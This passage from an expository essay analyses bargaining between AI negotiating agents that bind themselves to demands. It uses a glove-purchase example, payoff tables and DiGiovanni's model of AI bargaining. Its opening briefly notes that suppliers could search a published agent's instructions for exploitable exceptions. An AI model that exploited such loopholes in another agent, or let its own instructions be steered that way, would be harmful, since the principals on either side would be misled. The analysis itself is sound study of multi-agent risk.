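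*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of exploitation more generally and predicts that it will favour the more capable agent, which is better at finding flaws. It also notes that a principal may commit to a policy, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it at the time.

If the hospital group publishes its agent's instructions, suppliers can confirm that the agent is firm, but they can also search for exceptions more efficiently. Keeping the instructions secret makes the agent's firmness harder to prove. A hard limit in a separate program avoids most of this problem, because a program with a limit of $4.40 will reject a price of $5.00 however the supplier words the offer.

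### When both sides bind themselves

So far only the buyer has had a device. If the supplier has one too, both can throw away the steering wheel.

Suppose two agents have 100 to divide. Before they talk, each either binds itself to demand 70 or stays flexible, without knowing what the other has chosen. Two flexible agents split the money evenly, and a flexible agent gives way to a bound one. Two bound agents can't agree, so they get nothing. The first number in each cell is the first agent's share:

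| | Second agent stays flexible | Second agent binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| First agent stays flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| First agent binds itself | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Each agent wants to bind itself if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other binds itself. This gives two equilibria, each with exactly one agent bound, but agents that meet as strangers have no way to know which of them should be bound. A reputation would help, since an agent known for binding itself could expect the other to stay flexible.

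In the remaining equilibrium, both agents choose at random whether to bind themselves. If the other agent binds itself with probability *q*, an agent gets 70 × (1 − *q*) on average from binding itself and 30 × *q* + 50 × (1 − *q*) from staying flexible. The two are equal when *q* is 0.4. Both agents are then bound 16% of the time, and those talks fail. Each agent gets 42 on average, compared with 50 if neither could bind itself.

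Larger demands make the problem worse. If the bound agents demand *d* instead of 70, each binds itself with probability (*d* − 50) / 50:

| Demand | Chance that each agent binds itself | Talks that fail | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

A greedier demand makes binding less attractive only because the other agent then binds more often. At a demand of 90, most talks fail.

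If one agent can bind itself first and show that it has done so, it gets 70 and the talks succeed, so both agents have a reason to hurry. Software can bind itself within milliseconds, possibly before it knows anything about the other side's needs or has checked whether the other side is already bound. If both hurry, they can end up in the bottom right-hand cell without either intending it.

Copies of the same model might avoid this. If each agent expects the other to choose as it does, it expects 0 from binding itself and 50 from staying flexible. But a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent have different instructions even when they share a model, so neither can be sure that the other will choose as it does.

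### Commitments that leave a way out

The simplest remedy is a coin toss that both agents can see. One binds itself if the coin lands heads, and the other if it lands tails. Each gets 50 on average, and no talks fail. The agent that loses the toss has no reason to bind itself too, because it would then get nothing instead of 30.

An agent can also make its commitment conditional. It could bind itself to demand 70 from a flexible opponent but insist on an even split with a bound one. Two agents with this rule would get 50 each. They would refuse an agent that demanded 70 unconditionally, and it would get nothing. This works only if each side can check the other's rule, as in Tennenholtz's game, and both agree on what counts as an even split.

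Glove negotiators might well disagree about which midpoint to use. The midpoint between the supplier's cost of $3.80 and the group's alternative of $5.20 is $4.50, while the midpoint between their demands of $4.40 and $5.00 is $4.70. Each side could sincerely bind itself to the midpoint it preferred, and the talks would then fail over a difference of 20 cents a box.

A less rigid rule would limit the damage. Suppose one agent considers 50 fair and the other has committed to demanding 60. The first agent could accept that demand 80% of the time. The other would then get 48 on average, less than the fair 50, so it would gain nothing by demanding 60, but four in five of these talks would still succeed. The first agent would have to make its random choice once and stick to it, since an opponent that could keep trying would eventually get its 60.

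The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, has a more general model of such choices, set out in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). The model divides an encounter into two phases. Before bargaining, each agent can bind itself, gather or refuse information about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways, for instance by thinking longer. Bargaining begins once both know which program the other has committed to. The programs then make demands, and each specifies what its agent will do if the demands are incompatible.

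The commitments can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. A completely flexible Bob would end up with nothing, so he has a reason to bind himself at least a little.

Bob could make a partial commitment by ruling out any share below half while leaving the rest of his program open until he has learned more. An agent could also hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice, or its developer could publish fairness rules for it that outsiders can audit. Partial commitments reduce the pressure to settle everything in the first millisecond, but they can still be incompatible, for example if each side rules out accepting less than 60 percent.

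A negotiator can also defend itself by refusing information. If Bob knows that Alice can't see his commitments, he has less to gain from binding himself early to a high demand, because it can't influence her. Alice could refuse to look until she can make a more sophisticated commitment of her own. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob might do the same, and each could then make a commitment without knowing about the other's.

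The contracts and mediators in *CoopEval* suggest a more ordinary solution, in which the two sides sign one agreement instead of binding themselves separately. They would still have to bargain over its terms, and language models did this poorly in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) when the two sides' positions were unequal, as those of a hospital group and a small supplier often are.

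DiGiovanni deliberately leaves several complications out of the model. Every commitment in it is fully credible, and neither side has private information. Neither assumption holds in the glove negotiation, because the supplier can't see the group's budget and can't rule out a phone call from its purchasing manager. The model also covers only two agents at a time and doesn't explicitly include reputation. A supplier that expected to meet other bound buyers might let this week's sale fail, at a cost of $6,000, to discourage them from binding themselves next week.
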